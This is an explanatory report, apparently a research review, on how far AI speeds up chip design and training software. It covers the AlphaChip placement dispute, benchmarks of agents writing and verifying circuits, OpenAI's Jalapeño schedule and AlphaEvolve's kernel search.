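
Those who expect acceleration reply that the old loop depended on people, so faster chips sped up the calculations but not the engineers' thinking. If calculation takes up a fifth of the time it takes to design a chip, doubling computer speed shortens the job by only a tenth. Once AI does the thinking as well, the same improvement could double the number of AI designers or make each of them twice as fast.

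The historical record gives this reply some support, because the steady trend required a rapidly growing workforce. Economists estimate that keeping chips improving at the traditional rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training more people takes years and costs a lot. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company with capable AI researchers could run 18 times as many of them within hours, by taking chips away from other work, or within weeks, by installing more. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the company could run that many after little more than a year at no extra cost. They add that this applies only to the thinking, since AI researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

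So the history of chipmaking doesn't rule out acceleration, but the reply depends on AI taking over nearly all of the human work. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives a rough calculation for partial automation. When AI can do half of the tasks, people can focus on the other half, which is like having twice as many staff. At 90%, it is like having ten times as many. These are large gains, but the remaining tasks still limit progress, and AI is likely to master different tasks at different times, which would spread the gains over years.

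Naam (2026), a futurist who expects AI to keep advancing extremely fast, doubts in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that even full automation would make AI's self-improvement loop sustain itself. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger, partly because new ideas are getting harder to find and keeping up the present pace takes exponentially growing resources. Naam adds that better data could change this conclusion. By contrast, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if the returns to software research stayed as high as some historical estimates suggest and nothing else got in the way. Both estimates concern AI research as a whole, or its software, so neither settles the question for chips.

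### Doubts about the quantum loop

Sceptics of quantum computing for AI generally accept that large error-corrected machines are possible and would be useful for simulating molecules, but they doubt that these machines would do much for AI. Training a neural network means performing huge numbers of simple operations on huge amounts of data, which accelerators do well. Quantum computers are much slower at such work, and the speed-ups that don't depend on special structure in the problem are so small that error correction and data loading cancel them out. Ordinary algorithms and chips also keep improving. AI could therefore help a great deal in building quantum computers that do very little to improve AI, in which case there would be no feedback loop.

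### Where the two sides part

Both sides agree that AI already helps to design hardware and that AI developers need a great deal of it. They disagree on five questions:

1. How much of the design work does AI really do? Self-sustaining acceleration requires AI to take over nearly all the thinking, including verification. If it takes over only some steps, engineers still limit the pace.
2. How much do AI's designs speed up training? What counts is the improvement over what engineers would have achieved without AI, and how much of it carries over from a single component or kernel to a whole training run.
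3. How long does each turn of the loop take? Optimists expect AI to shorten the physical steps and to make each generation of chips much better than the last. Sceptics expect manufacturing and construction to keep the turns long.
4. Do the returns to research hold up? Chips have improved exponentially for decades, but with many more researchers. Optimists think AI can supply the extra effort faster than the problems get harder, and sceptics think it can't, or that physical limits will come first.
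5. Do quantum speed-ups survive their overheads? The dispute is over whether any task that AI developers care about is larger than the crossover point.

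## Whether machine learning lays out chips better than engineers do

Google has used AlphaChip to lay out parts of its TPUs since 2020, which makes it the longest-running test of whether AI can design better AI chips. Its developers report that it outperforms engineers. Academics who ran Google's released code found that it usually did worse than commercial software and, on larger designs, worse than engineers. It also often did worse than a search method from the 1980s. The dispute has lasted for years, partly because the TPU designs behind Google's claim are secret.

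### What macro placement involves

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computing core. A TPU block contains up to a few hundred macros, which are mostly memories, and millions of standard cells, the small logic gates that fill the space between them. The macros are large and must not overlap. If they are placed badly, wires have to be longer, which uses more power and delays signals, or one area has more wires than can fit.

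There are far too many layouts to check them all. There are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways to arrange 1,000 items on a grid of 1,000 cells, according to Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, compared with about 10³⁶⁰ possible games of Go. Placement software therefore searches with the help of a quick estimate of quality. For each set of points that a wire must connect, it finds the smallest rectangle that contains them and adds the rectangle's width to its height:

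(max *x* − min *x*) + (max *y* − min *y*)

The sum over all the connections approximates the total wire length.

Simulated annealing, the method from the 1980s, starts with a rough layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps changes that help. To avoid getting stuck, it also accepts some that make the layout worse, but less often as the search goes on. RePlAce, from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), treats the components as electric charges that push each other apart, and moves all of them at once. Chip companies mostly buy placement software from vendors such as Cadence and Synopsys. Mirhoseini and colleagues write that even with such software, engineers spent months revising layouts and waited up to 72 hours for it to evaluate each one.

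### How AlphaChip works

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to make choices that earn a high score. It places the macros one at a time on a grid, starting with the largest. For each macro, the network gives every grid cell a probability, and the program rules out cells that are already too full. Once all the macros are in place, a simpler method positions the standard cells in clusters, as if springs connected them. Only then does the network receive its score:

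score = −wire length − λ × congestion − γ × density

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is in the busiest areas, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The researchers set both λ and γ to 0.01. The score leaves out power and timing because training the network takes tens of thousands of practice layouts, and commercial software takes hours to evaluate each one. The researchers used wire length as a proxy for power and timing.

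The network has to recognise useful patterns in circuits it has never seen. It represents each component and each connection as a list of numbers. Each connection updates its list from the two components it joins, and each component then averages the lists of its connections. Repeating these steps spreads information through the circuit. The researchers first trained this part of the network to predict the scores of 10,000 existing layouts.

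The whole system then trained on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, a stage called pre-training. For each new block, it trained for up to six more hours on 16 GPUs. Mirhoseini and colleagues report that pre-training on more blocks produced better layouts in less time. This result is the basis for the idea that AlphaChip improves with experience, as an engineer does.

The paper's main claim is that AlphaChip produces layouts in under six hours that are "superior or comparable" to those of engineers on all key measures. The evidence was a comparison with engineers' layouts for five TPU blocks that were not in the training set. Google had used those engineers' layouts in its previous TPU.

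AlphaChip came closer to meeting the timing target on the slowest path in all five blocks, by 6 to 52 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Its wires were 2–6% shorter in three blocks and 0.3% longer in the other two. Its layouts used less power in three blocks and slightly more in two. But the total time by which paths missed the target was greater in three blocks. It therefore seems fair to call the layouts "comparable", but whether they are "superior" depends on the measure. RePlAce took less than an hour on a single processor, but its layouts for three of the blocks were unusable by the paper's criteria.

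### The first outside test

Andrew Kahng, a placement researcher at UCSD, wrote a commentary for *Nature* that welcomed the paper and predicted that industry would try to replicate it. His own group tried to do so in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). They used the code Google had released and reconstructed two parts that Google had supplied only as compiled programs. They tested the method on three open designs, with 133, 220 and 324 macros, each in an older 45-nanometre technology and a newer 12-nanometre one. Commercial software finished every layout in the same way, so differences in the results came from the macro positions.

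Simulated annealing scored better than Google's method in four of the six cases and produced shorter wires in five, though Google's method had less total lateness in four. Cadence's placer produced wires 14–41% shorter in all six. Engineers also did better than Google's method on the two larger designs. Annealing also scored better on all 17 older IBM designs, which researchers often use for comparisons.

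The study also found that, among good layouts of one design, the score had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the final wire length and 0.05 with power. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. A system can therefore become very good at raising its score without making much better chips.

Markov (2024), a placement researcher, combined these results in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* with an unpublished study from a second team at Google, which had also found annealing better. Markov argues that a method that places macros one by one, unlike annealing, can't go back and fix early mistakes. Markov also points out that the six hours exclude pre-training, and that five blocks are too few when timing results vary so much between runs.

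Markov also criticizes the original paper for leaving out that AlphaChip used positions from a commercial tool to group the standard cells before it began the layout. In the 2023 tests, using these positions shortened the final wires by 7–10%.

### The reply and *Nature*'s investigation

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, reply that the UCSD group skipped pre-training and so did not test their method. They compare this to judging AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, by a version that had never seen a game of Go. They report that on the smallest of the open designs, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. They also object that the UCSD group used 26 processes to collect practice data instead of 512, used half as many GPUs, stopped training too early, and chose chip technologies much older than those in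 TPUs. They report that when they removed the head start on one TPU block, the wires became slightly shorter.

The developers' most direct evidence is a comparison from May 2020, in which engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing where each came from. A panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial placer on 13 blocks, lost on four and tied on three. Against another, it won on 15, lost on one and tied on four. AlphaChip produced the best layout most often, followed by the engineers. This test was better designed than the five-block comparison, but the developers ran it, and they say that software licences forbid them to publish comparisons with the commercial tools.

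They also cite AlphaChip's use in real chips. Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, AlphaChip's wires were 3.2% shorter than the engineers' in v5e and 6.2% shorter in Trillium. Google DeepMind also says that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its most advanced chips, but gives no figures.

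Markov suggests that Google may have used AlphaChip on unimportant blocks to support its own research. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project, and they say they took a long time to win the TPU team's trust. Continued use over several generations is good evidence that AlphaChip's layouts were at least acceptable, but weaker evidence that it is better than engineers in general. If the team chose AlphaChip's layout only where it was better than the engineers', the average would show an improvement even if AlphaChip's layouts were worse on every other block.

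Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Google's researchers were testing their own invention, and Kahng helped create RePlAce. Goldie and colleagues object that Markov did not disclose that he co-wrote the unpublished Google study or that he held a senior position at Synopsys, which sells competing software. They also say a Google committee found that the study's data did not support its conclusions. Markov's article also refers to allegations of research fraud in a former Google employee's lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues deny the allegations and cite a court filing in which a Google investigator states that the employee admitted he had no evidence.

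*Nature* added a note in September 2023 warning readers that it was investigating the paper's performance claims. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum by the original authors, who also released a network pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor who told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". Markov replies that the addendum contains results on just one more secret block and doesn't resolve the main problems. The editors' decision means they saw no need to correct or retract the paper, but they did not publish an independent rerun of its experiments.

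### The second test, with Google's trained network

The released network let the UCSD group address most of the complaints. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025, they started from Google's pre-trained network, doubled the recommended training and used 256 data-collecting processes. They also added a 7-nanometre technology, giving nine cases in all, and improved their simulated annealing.

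The results on two of the designs in 7-nanometre technology show how the methods differ:

| Method | Ariane: wire length (m) | Ariane: total lateness (ns) | BlackParrot: wire length (m) | BlackParrot: total lateness (ns) | Time taken on BlackParrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.01 | 105 | 8.88 | 1,449 | 58 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.89 | 141 | 7.27 | 425 | 10 hours |
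| RePlAce | 0.92 | 124 | 6.72 | 590 | 12 minutes |
| Cadence's placer | 0.84 | 146 | 6.10 | 240 | 39 minutes |
| Engineers | 1.18 | 82 | 6.52 | 357 | Under 12 hours |

On Ariane, a small processor core, only the engineers' layout had better timing than AlphaChip's. On BlackParrot, a larger four-core processor, AlphaChip came last on both measures. Across all nine cases, Cadence's placer produced wires 9–34% shorter than AlphaChip's. Annealing produced shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven cases and a better score in six, but AlphaChip's layouts had less total lateness slightly more often than annealing's did.

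Small differences in timing don't mean much here. When Cheng and colleagues trained the system from scratch nine times on Ariane, total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. Delay on the slowest path had a standard deviation of 30 picoseconds, about as large as the gains Google reported in 2021. AlphaChip did better on that measure in all five of Google's blocks, which is unlikely to be luck alone, but five is a small sample.

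The new tests support Google's researchers on some points. Starting positions from a commercial tool no longer gave any clear benefit. On the largest design, which had 532 macros, the network never learned to produce good layouts without pre-training. Even there, annealing produced wires 12% shorter than the pre-trained AlphaChip's and took 10 hours instead of 189. On Ariane, pre-training had little effect on how quickly the network reached a good layout.

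Some objections to the UCSD group's comparison remain. The 7-nanometre technology is an academic model rather than a factory's actual process, and the one public Google design lacks the data needed to measure final power and timing. The main comparison also uses the original method of positioning standard cells, although Goldie and colleagues now recommend a better one, DREAMPlace. The UCSD group left out DREAMPlace because it wanted to evaluate the 2021 paper's claims.

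### What outsiders can and can't check

Both sides accept that Google has manufactured TPUs with AlphaChip layouts, that the method uses far more computing than older placers, and that its score is an imperfect guide to the quality of the finished chip. They disagree about whether tests on open designs are good evidence of how it performs on TPUs. AlphaChip may do well on TPU blocks because Google first trains it on earlier versions of similar blocks. If so, both sets of results would be right, and AlphaChip could be useful to Google but a poor general-purpose placer.

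Outsiders can't test this explanation or repeat the blind comparison without the TPU blocks, the engineers' layouts and the settings of the commercial tools. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no outsiders who had published a reproduction of the 2021 claims. Goldie and colleagues answer that a separate team at Google replicated the results before releasing the code. They also complain that the UCSD group would not share some of the files needed to repeat its 2023 tests.

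Markov, quoted by the journalist Mark Halper, contrasts AlphaChip with AlphaFold, an AI system for predicting protein structures whose results many academic groups validated through an open competition. Chip placement has had similar competitions for two decades. Madden (2026), a placement researcher at Binghamton University, credits them with rapid progress because independent experts run the tools and check every result.

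A 2026 contest used the IBM designs and the same kind of score as AlphaChip. *How team Archgen Ranked First*, by naveenvenkat, reports that the winning entry averaged 0.95 (lower is better). In the 2023 study, Google's method averaged about 2.4 on these designs, annealing 2.1 and RePlAce 1.5. If the organisers weighted the score the same way, placement software has improved a lot since then. But the designs date from 2004, and a layout with a better score may not make a better chip.

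Researchers are also trying to improve how placements are scored. *PPAPlace* (2026) proposes objectives that span several stages of the design process, rather than scoring macro positions alone. The title of another paper, *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026), suggests that at least some researchers think the original goal hasn't been met.

### How much better placement could matter

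In an experiment from its 2023 study, the UCSD group randomly swapped macros of the same size in finished layouts. This made the wires 16% longer in one design and 34% longer in another, but raised power use by only 1.5% and 6.5%. On a third design, the software couldn't complete the layout. Bad placement can therefore ruin a chip, but once a layout is good, further improvements bring much smaller gains.

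If power changed in the same proportion in TPUs, the 6.2% shorter wires in Trillium would save roughly 1% of the power in the blocks that AlphaChip laid out. This estimate is rough, since wires may matter more in newer technologies and better timing could also allow a faster clock. In a data centre with a fixed power supply, a 1% saving across the whole chip would allow about 1% more computing. Chips in the largest training runs have been getting 1.41 times as fast each year, so a 1% gain equals about ten days of progress at that rate. The largest difference in power between AlphaChip and Cadence's placer in the nine tests was 8%, in Cadence's favour, which would equal about three months of progress.

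The savings in design time are probably modest too. Mirhoseini and colleagues expected their method to save thousands of hours of human effort per TPU generation. An engineer works about 2,000 hours a year, so that is a few years of one person's work. Verification takes most of a chip's development schedule, and placement is one of many tasks in the rest. If placement took 5% of the schedule, doing it instantly would make the whole project only about 5% faster, and manufacturing the chip would still take months.

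Fast placement could matter more by changing which chips engineers choose to build. Mirhoseini and colleagues point out that architects can't compare many designs if it takes months to lay out each one accurately. Ricursive Intelligence, founded by AlphaChip's creators, hopes to gain from this kind of speed. But architects may not need machine learning to get it. In the 2025 tests, Cadence's placer finished every design in under two hours. AlphaChip took between 1.5 and 8 days, though the testers estimate it would have run 2.6 times faster on the hardware Google recommends.

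## How much of a chip AI agents can now design

AlphaChip carries out only one step of chip design, macro placement. Language-model agents can attempt most of the others. An agent is a large language model that can run programs and use the results to choose its next step, so it can work for hours without help, writing, testing and correcting a circuit. By late 2026, agents could write most small circuits correctly, and companies had used them to produce a few complete designs. But agents still failed at most full verification jobs, and nobody had measured how much time they save on a whole chip project.

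### How an agent writes and corrects a circuit

*CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera et al., 2026) describes a typical loop. An engineer picks an existing circuit to beat, describes what the new one must do, and supplies tests. The agent writes the RTL. Other software turns the RTL into a simulator and runs the tests. The longest tests run on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. If the circuit is wrong or too slow, the agent receives the results and tries again.

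A simulation might show that a counter held 4 when it should have held 2. The agent looks for the line responsible, changes it and reruns the test. Once the tests pass, it can run synthesis software to find out how much area the circuit needs and whether its signals arrive in time. If it then changes the RTL to fix a timing problem, it has to repeat the tests.

Some of these tools are slow. A simulation takes seconds, synthesis takes minutes and a layout can take tens of minutes (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *CLOSER-Bench*). Larger designs take longer. For *AIChipBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents build accelerators for small language models. One round of tests and synthesis on one design took 162 minutes, so a 12-hour attempt had room for fewer than five rounds.

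An agent can also be wrong about whether its latest change helped, because a one-line edit can break something that worked before. *ChipArc* (Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an ordinary program to test each new version and keep it only if it gets further than the best one so far.

Agents produce acceptable designs much more often when error reports are more specific. The accelerators in *AIChipBench* store intermediate results from one word to the next, and a mistake in a stored value may not affect the output until several words later. When agents learned only that an output was wrong, 144 of 384 attempts produced an acceptable design. That number rose to 208 when they also learned that some stored value was wrong, and to 295 when the report identified the first wrong value. The agent time spent per acceptable design fell from 13.4 hours to 6.5. Chip companies could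 make such improvements without waiting for better models.

### From small modules to whole accelerators

The table combines results from these two papers with those from *HWE-Bench* (Cui, Hou and colleagues, 2026) and *DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026). Models and scoring rules vary across the papers, so only large differences in the results mean much.

| Job | Benchmark | Tasks | Success rate |
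|---|---|---|---|
| Write or change a small module | CVDP, code-writing part | 92 | 97% |
| Write a more realistic module | ChipBench, code-writing part | 43 | 88% |
| Fix a real bug in a complete project | HWE-Bench | 417 | 71% |
| Adapt an accelerator to another language model | AIChipBench | 6 | 48–79% of attempts, depending on the task |
| Build a full-size accelerator without a working example | AIChipBench | 4 | 26–40% of attempts, depending on the task |
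| Build a complete testbench for a design | DVBench | 95 | 21% |

CVDP is a set of 783 problems from NVIDIA. Its creators argued that older benchmarks had become too easy and too narrow, according to *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (2026). The part of CVDP shown in the table is now nearly solved too, but it contains no verification problems. *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) gives one reason why researchers often leave verification out: scoring CVDP's 187 problems about writing tests and checks requires a commercial simulator.

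Even in small modules, agents have more trouble with sequential logic, where the output depends on earlier inputs. *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.8% of single-module problems overall but only 71.7% of those on sequential logic. Most leading models solved 85–100% of the arithmetic problems, which are closer to ordinary programming.

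Large projects are even harder. On HWE-Bench, GPT-5.4 fixed 97% of the bugs in one small processor but only 64% in OpenTitan, a complete security chip with about 1.5 million lines of code. Agents often looked for the fault in the wrong place, or fixed the RTL without updating the settings and tests that depended on it. These results are from April 2026, so newer models may do better.

The accelerator tasks are the closest to the work that matters for AI. Four agents, built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, had 48–61% of their designs accepted on average. When the researchers retested 69 accepted designs on new inputs, 45 made at least one mistake. The designs handled 96% of the test sequences perfectly, but even a rare mistake can force a respin. The researchers also gave agents a correct design and asked them to speed it up without using much more area. 37% of attempts succeeded, typically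 with a speedup of 12–17%, while more than a third ended without a correct design.

### Why verification is harder

An agent that writes RTL has a clear target, to pass the tests. An agent that does verification has to write the tests, and it has no simple way to check whether they are good enough. If a testbench finds no errors, the design may be correct or the testbench may be weak.

A testbench feeds inputs to the design and compares the outputs with those of a reference model, a separate program that predicts the right answer. Most large companies build testbenches with a standard framework, the Universal Verification Methodology. An engineer writes 3,000–8,000 lines of code over 40–100 hours for a moderately complex block that connects two kinds of data link, according to *An Agentic Python Framework for LLM-Driven UVM Testbench Synthesis* (2026).

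Qian and colleagues measured the quality of testbenches by making ten faulty versions of each of 95 designs, with one plausible bug in each version. The agent saw the specification but not the design's code. It succeeded only if its testbench accepted the correct design, caught all ten bugs and exercised at least 90% of the design by four measures, and its reference model was exactly right.

The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 20 designs. Its testbenches all compiled, and 90 of them accepted the correct design. On average they caught 86% of the bugs, but they caught all ten on only 56% of the designs. In a typical failure, the agent was testing a network filter that should accept packets with a particular type number. It tried several wrong numbers, but none that differed from the right one only in the last bit, so it missed a faulty filter that ignored that bit.

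The 21% probably understates what agents could do in a company. They most often failed by not exercising enough of the design, and they didn't get the reports that engineers normally use to check this. They also spent only about 16 minutes on each design. But requiring them to catch every bug is realistic. Exercising a design thoroughly also doesn't guarantee finding all its bugs. The best agent exercised 35 designs thoroughly enough, but caught all ten bugs in only 25 of them.

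In a small experiment, Zhou and colleagues had three AI agents repair and then verify the same circuit, a data converter. All three fixed its two bugs. Each agent then built a testbench for it. An agent based on GPT-5.6 caught all 17 hidden faults in about 11 minutes, a second caught one, and the third rejected the correct design. Each agent tried only once, so the ranking means little, but being able to fix the circuit didn't guarantee that an agent could verify it.

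Weak tests also inflate the scores for writing RTL. The ChipArc researchers checked 448 of their designs that had passed CVDP's official tests and found that 31 were wrong. The true number could be higher, because they had a correct design to compare with in fewer than half of the cases. Wang points out in *Between Spark and Silicon* that when the same agent writes both the circuit and its tests, it can misread the specification the same way in both, so the faulty circuit passes.

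Agents do better where people have already built demanding tests. In the CHIA study, agents improved an open-source processor, which then ran a standard set of programs, more than 25 trillion instructions in all, without an error. This suggests agents will be most useful at first for revising existing chips, which already have tests built up over years.

### Complete designs from agents

A few companies have let agents take a chip design from a written description to a finished layout. In *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), an agent was given a 219-word description of a processor. After 12 hours it had produced a finished layout with a clock speed of 1.48 GHz and about the performance of a cheap Intel laptop processor from 2011. The layout is 70 micrometres on each side, and the largest single chips have more than 100,000 times its area. Verkor, the company behind the agent,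 reports in *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) that the first version needed a very precise specification and had trouble with timing. Some engineers also suspected that the underlying models had seen similar processors in their training data. The second version spent about 80 hours building an accelerator for language models.

The boldest claim comes from an August 2026 press release by Architect Labs, a start-up. The company says that two people wrote the specification for an AI accelerator named Redwood, and that its AI system then generated and verified everything else in under two weeks, including the RTL, testbenches, formal proofs, firmware and kernels. It also reports that its tests covered over 95% of every block and that the first version had no bugs when it ran on real hardware.

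That hardware was an AMD FPGA, on which Redwood ran language models of several billion parameters at 250 MHz. The company demonstrated Redwood at a conference. If the account is accurate, the design works and the agents did much of the engineering. But Redwood doesn't yet exist as a chip of its own. The company projects that on an older Samsung manufacturing process it would be 1.75 times as fast as NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots, and use a little over half the power. Although an FPGA can show how many clock cycles a task takes, it can't directly show how fast a custom chip's clock would run or how much power the chip would use, because both depend on the chip's own layout and manufacturing process.

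The two weeks also appear to exclude the time spent writing the specification. If the specification was very detailed, the two architects had already done much of the thinking before the two weeks began. Architect Labs presents Redwood as a feedback loop between AI and hardware, but it designed the chip mainly for robots, drones and other small devices. Such a chip would do little to help train large models unless the company scaled it up, which it says is possible.

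### Radio chips that engineers would not have drawn

Verkor's first processor follows a textbook plan, but AI has also produced working circuits that look nothing like those an engineer would draw. Radio-frequency chips, which send and receive signals in phones and radar, contain small metal structures that specialists have traditionally designed by hand. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton uses AI to work backwards from the required performance to a layout (Princeton University, 2025).

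The researchers trained a neural network to predict how a pattern of metal affects radio signals. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* explains that an evolutionary algorithm then varies the pattern many times and keeps the variants with the best predicted performance. The search takes minutes because the network's predictions replace slow simulations. The method doesn't use a language model.

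Sengupta writes in a 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* article that one amplifier looked like "an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code". Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which quotes the article, reports that the prototypes had more bandwidth, power and efficiency than the best earlier silicon circuits. A second group, at the University of Southern California, has since used several layers of metal instead of the Princeton group's one, and reports smaller and faster chips (USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026)).

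These results are stronger evidence than Redwood's projections because the researchers made the chips and measured them. They show that people had missed some good designs. But a few measurements can describe almost everything a radio amplifier does, so engineers can trust one without understanding its layout. An accelerator has far too many possible states to measure, and a design that engineers couldn't understand would be even harder to verify.

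### Jalapeño's calendar

The most important recent test of AI in designing a commercial accelerator is OpenAI's Jalapeño. OpenAI reports that the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, and believes this is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of its kind. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) date the start of design work to mid-2024 and count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out.

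Both figures can be right. ServeTheHome (2026) reports a conference talk in which OpenAI's engineers said they took nine months to get from the first RTL to tape-out. That would leave about seven months for hiring and deciding on the architecture.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring and design work begin |
| About February 2025 | Engineers begin writing RTL |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
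| About May 2026 | Engineers start testing the first chips |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes benchmarks, while a revised version is in the factory |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI expects to have a limited number of systems in use |
| Late 2027 | Most of the planned production |

The February and May dates follow from the reported intervals. The project should take almost three and a half years from the start of design to the bulk of production, and the nine months are less than a quarter of that.

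When OpenAI announced the chip in June, it gave few details of how its models had helped. In August it added that AI explored ways to build parts of the chip and shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification. Shan and colleagues report the only figures. According to OpenAI, AI assistance made the matrix engines 10% smaller and another type of arithmetic unit 8% smaller than the company's first versions, and the new blocks also had better timing and power. Engineers usually improve first versions without AI too, so the benefit of using AI may be smaller than these figures.

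The models also influenced the architecture. Jalapeño's cores can run very close to their peak speed, but only if programmers arrange for data to arrive at the right moment, which is tedious and hard to predict. Shan and colleagues think OpenAI accepted this difficulty because it expected Codex to write the kernels.

The chip seems good. In OpenAI's tests, it produced more text per unit of power than NVIDIA's newest chip, Rubin, did in results published a month earlier. OpenAI supplied the numbers, though SemiAnalysis watched some of the runs. The tests also used simpler workloads than many customers run.

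It's much harder to say how much time AI saved, because nobody built the same chip without it. Designing a custom chip from scratch usually takes 18 to 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's project was 2 to 2.7 times as fast if that range is comparable to its nine months, but only 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast if it's comparable to the 16 months. Other factors may also have sped up the project. Tom's Hardware says Broadcom reuses a lot of circuitry from one customer's chip to the next. Shan and colleagues mention a large budget, pragmatic decisions and a very skilled team, although they also take the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told CNBC that the size of the models' contribution "was very surprising to us", as All About Circuits reports. Brockman knows the project well, but has an interest in promoting the models.

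If AI did save nine months, the first systems would have taken about 39 months from the start of design without it, instead of 30, so AI made the project about 1.3 times as fast. That would be a substantial gain for one chip, and the models used are now more than a year old. OpenAI is already developing a second chip, but its schedule will give only partial evidence of how much AI speeds up design, because the team can reuse much of the first chip's design.

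### How an inference chip can help with training

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is for inference, or running models that have already been trained. The first Jalapeño systems will answer customers' queries. OpenAI still depends on NVIDIA and other suppliers for training, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*.

But training now also includes inference. When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind AlphaChip, the model attempts many problems and a program or another model grades the attempts. Producing the attempts is inference. If inference accounted for 80% of the computing cost of such a run, chips that halved the cost of inference would reduce the total by 40%. The first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, involves no such attempts, so these chips would not directly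 reduce its cost.

An inference chip can also take over customers' queries from NVIDIA's chips, which frees those chips for training. It could let a developer run more of the agents that write code and design hardware, too. Jalapeño could therefore become part of a hardware feedback loop, but with so few systems in use before 2027, it can hardly have affected the models of 2026.

### From faster steps to faster projects

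Design software companies report much larger gains than OpenAI's schedule suggests. Cadence claims up to ten times the productivity on some design and verification tasks, and Synopsys claims that it produced checked RTL up to 50 times faster in one demonstration. Wang warns against multiplying these figures together or treating them as reductions in project time, because the companies chose different tasks, starting points and standards for finished work.

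To show how gains in single steps might add up, Wang works through a hypothetical chip project:

| Stage | Share of original time | Assumed speed-up | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and RTL | 15% | 4 times | 4% |
| Verification | 35% | 2 times | 18% |
| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.25 times | 16% |
| Manufacture and assembly | 20% | 1.03 times | 19% |
| Testing the finished chip | 10% | 1.2 times | 8% |
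| Extra work to document the checks | – | – | 3% |

The project then takes 68% of the original time, which makes it about 1.47 times as fast. More cautious assumptions make it 1.16 times as fast, and more optimistic ones make it twice as fast. All the inputs are invented, but the calculation shows which stages matter. If agents could write the RTL instantly, the speed-up would rise only to 1.56, whereas instant verification would raise it to almost 2. Weak results on DVBench therefore matter more for the length of a project than strong results on CVDP.

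Real projects are more complicated because stages overlap. Faster agents can also create queues for testing. If agents propose 100 versions of a circuit a day, and each version needs two hours on one of four test machines, engineers can check only 48 a day.

Wang suggests measuring the time from when a change is requested until reviewers accept it. Teams with and without agents would make the same changes with the same tools, and hidden tests would show whether the faster team had let more bugs through. The study would also have to count failed attempts, engineers' time and the cost of setting up the agents. No public study has done this for chips. In ordinary programming, one randomised trial found that experienced developers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them. Those tools are long out of date, but the result shows why a comparison group is necessary.

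The biggest savings might come from catching mistakes before the chip is manufactured. Suppose a project has a one in four chance of a respin that takes six months. An agent that removed this risk by adding two weeks of checking to the design stage would shorten the project by a month on average.

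## How much AI-found code and model architectures speed up training

Developers can use better software found by AI much sooner than a better chip. Google has published the most detailed evidence of how much such software helps. Its agent AlphaEvolve made one important kernel 23% faster, which shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Other groups report much larger speedups, but mostly for single operations, for running models that are already trained, or in comparison with lightly tuned code.

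### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve improves a program by trial and error. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any version of the program and returns a score. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an earlier version from a database, along with a few others that show what has worked so far.
2. It sends them to a language model with their scores and asks for an improvement.
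3. It applies the edits that the model proposes.
4. It runs the evaluation function on the new version and stores the result in the database.

Programs with high scores are more likely to become starting points, but the database also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea. The agent gives new versions easy tests first, so that it wastes little computing on bad ones. The original AlphaEvolve used two Gemini 2.0 models, a fast one to produce many suggestions and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones. According to Google DeepMind, thousands of suggestions are enough for AlphaEvolve, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions and could change only a single function.

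Google DeepMind also tested AlphaEvolve with parts of it switched off. AlphaEvolve got worse at finding ways to multiply small matrices in fewer steps when it started from the same program every time, and when it had only a small language model. FunSearch, an earlier system, had not benefited from larger models. AlphaEvolve's results are therefore some evidence for the last step of a feedback loop, in which more capable models are more useful for improving the technology behind them.

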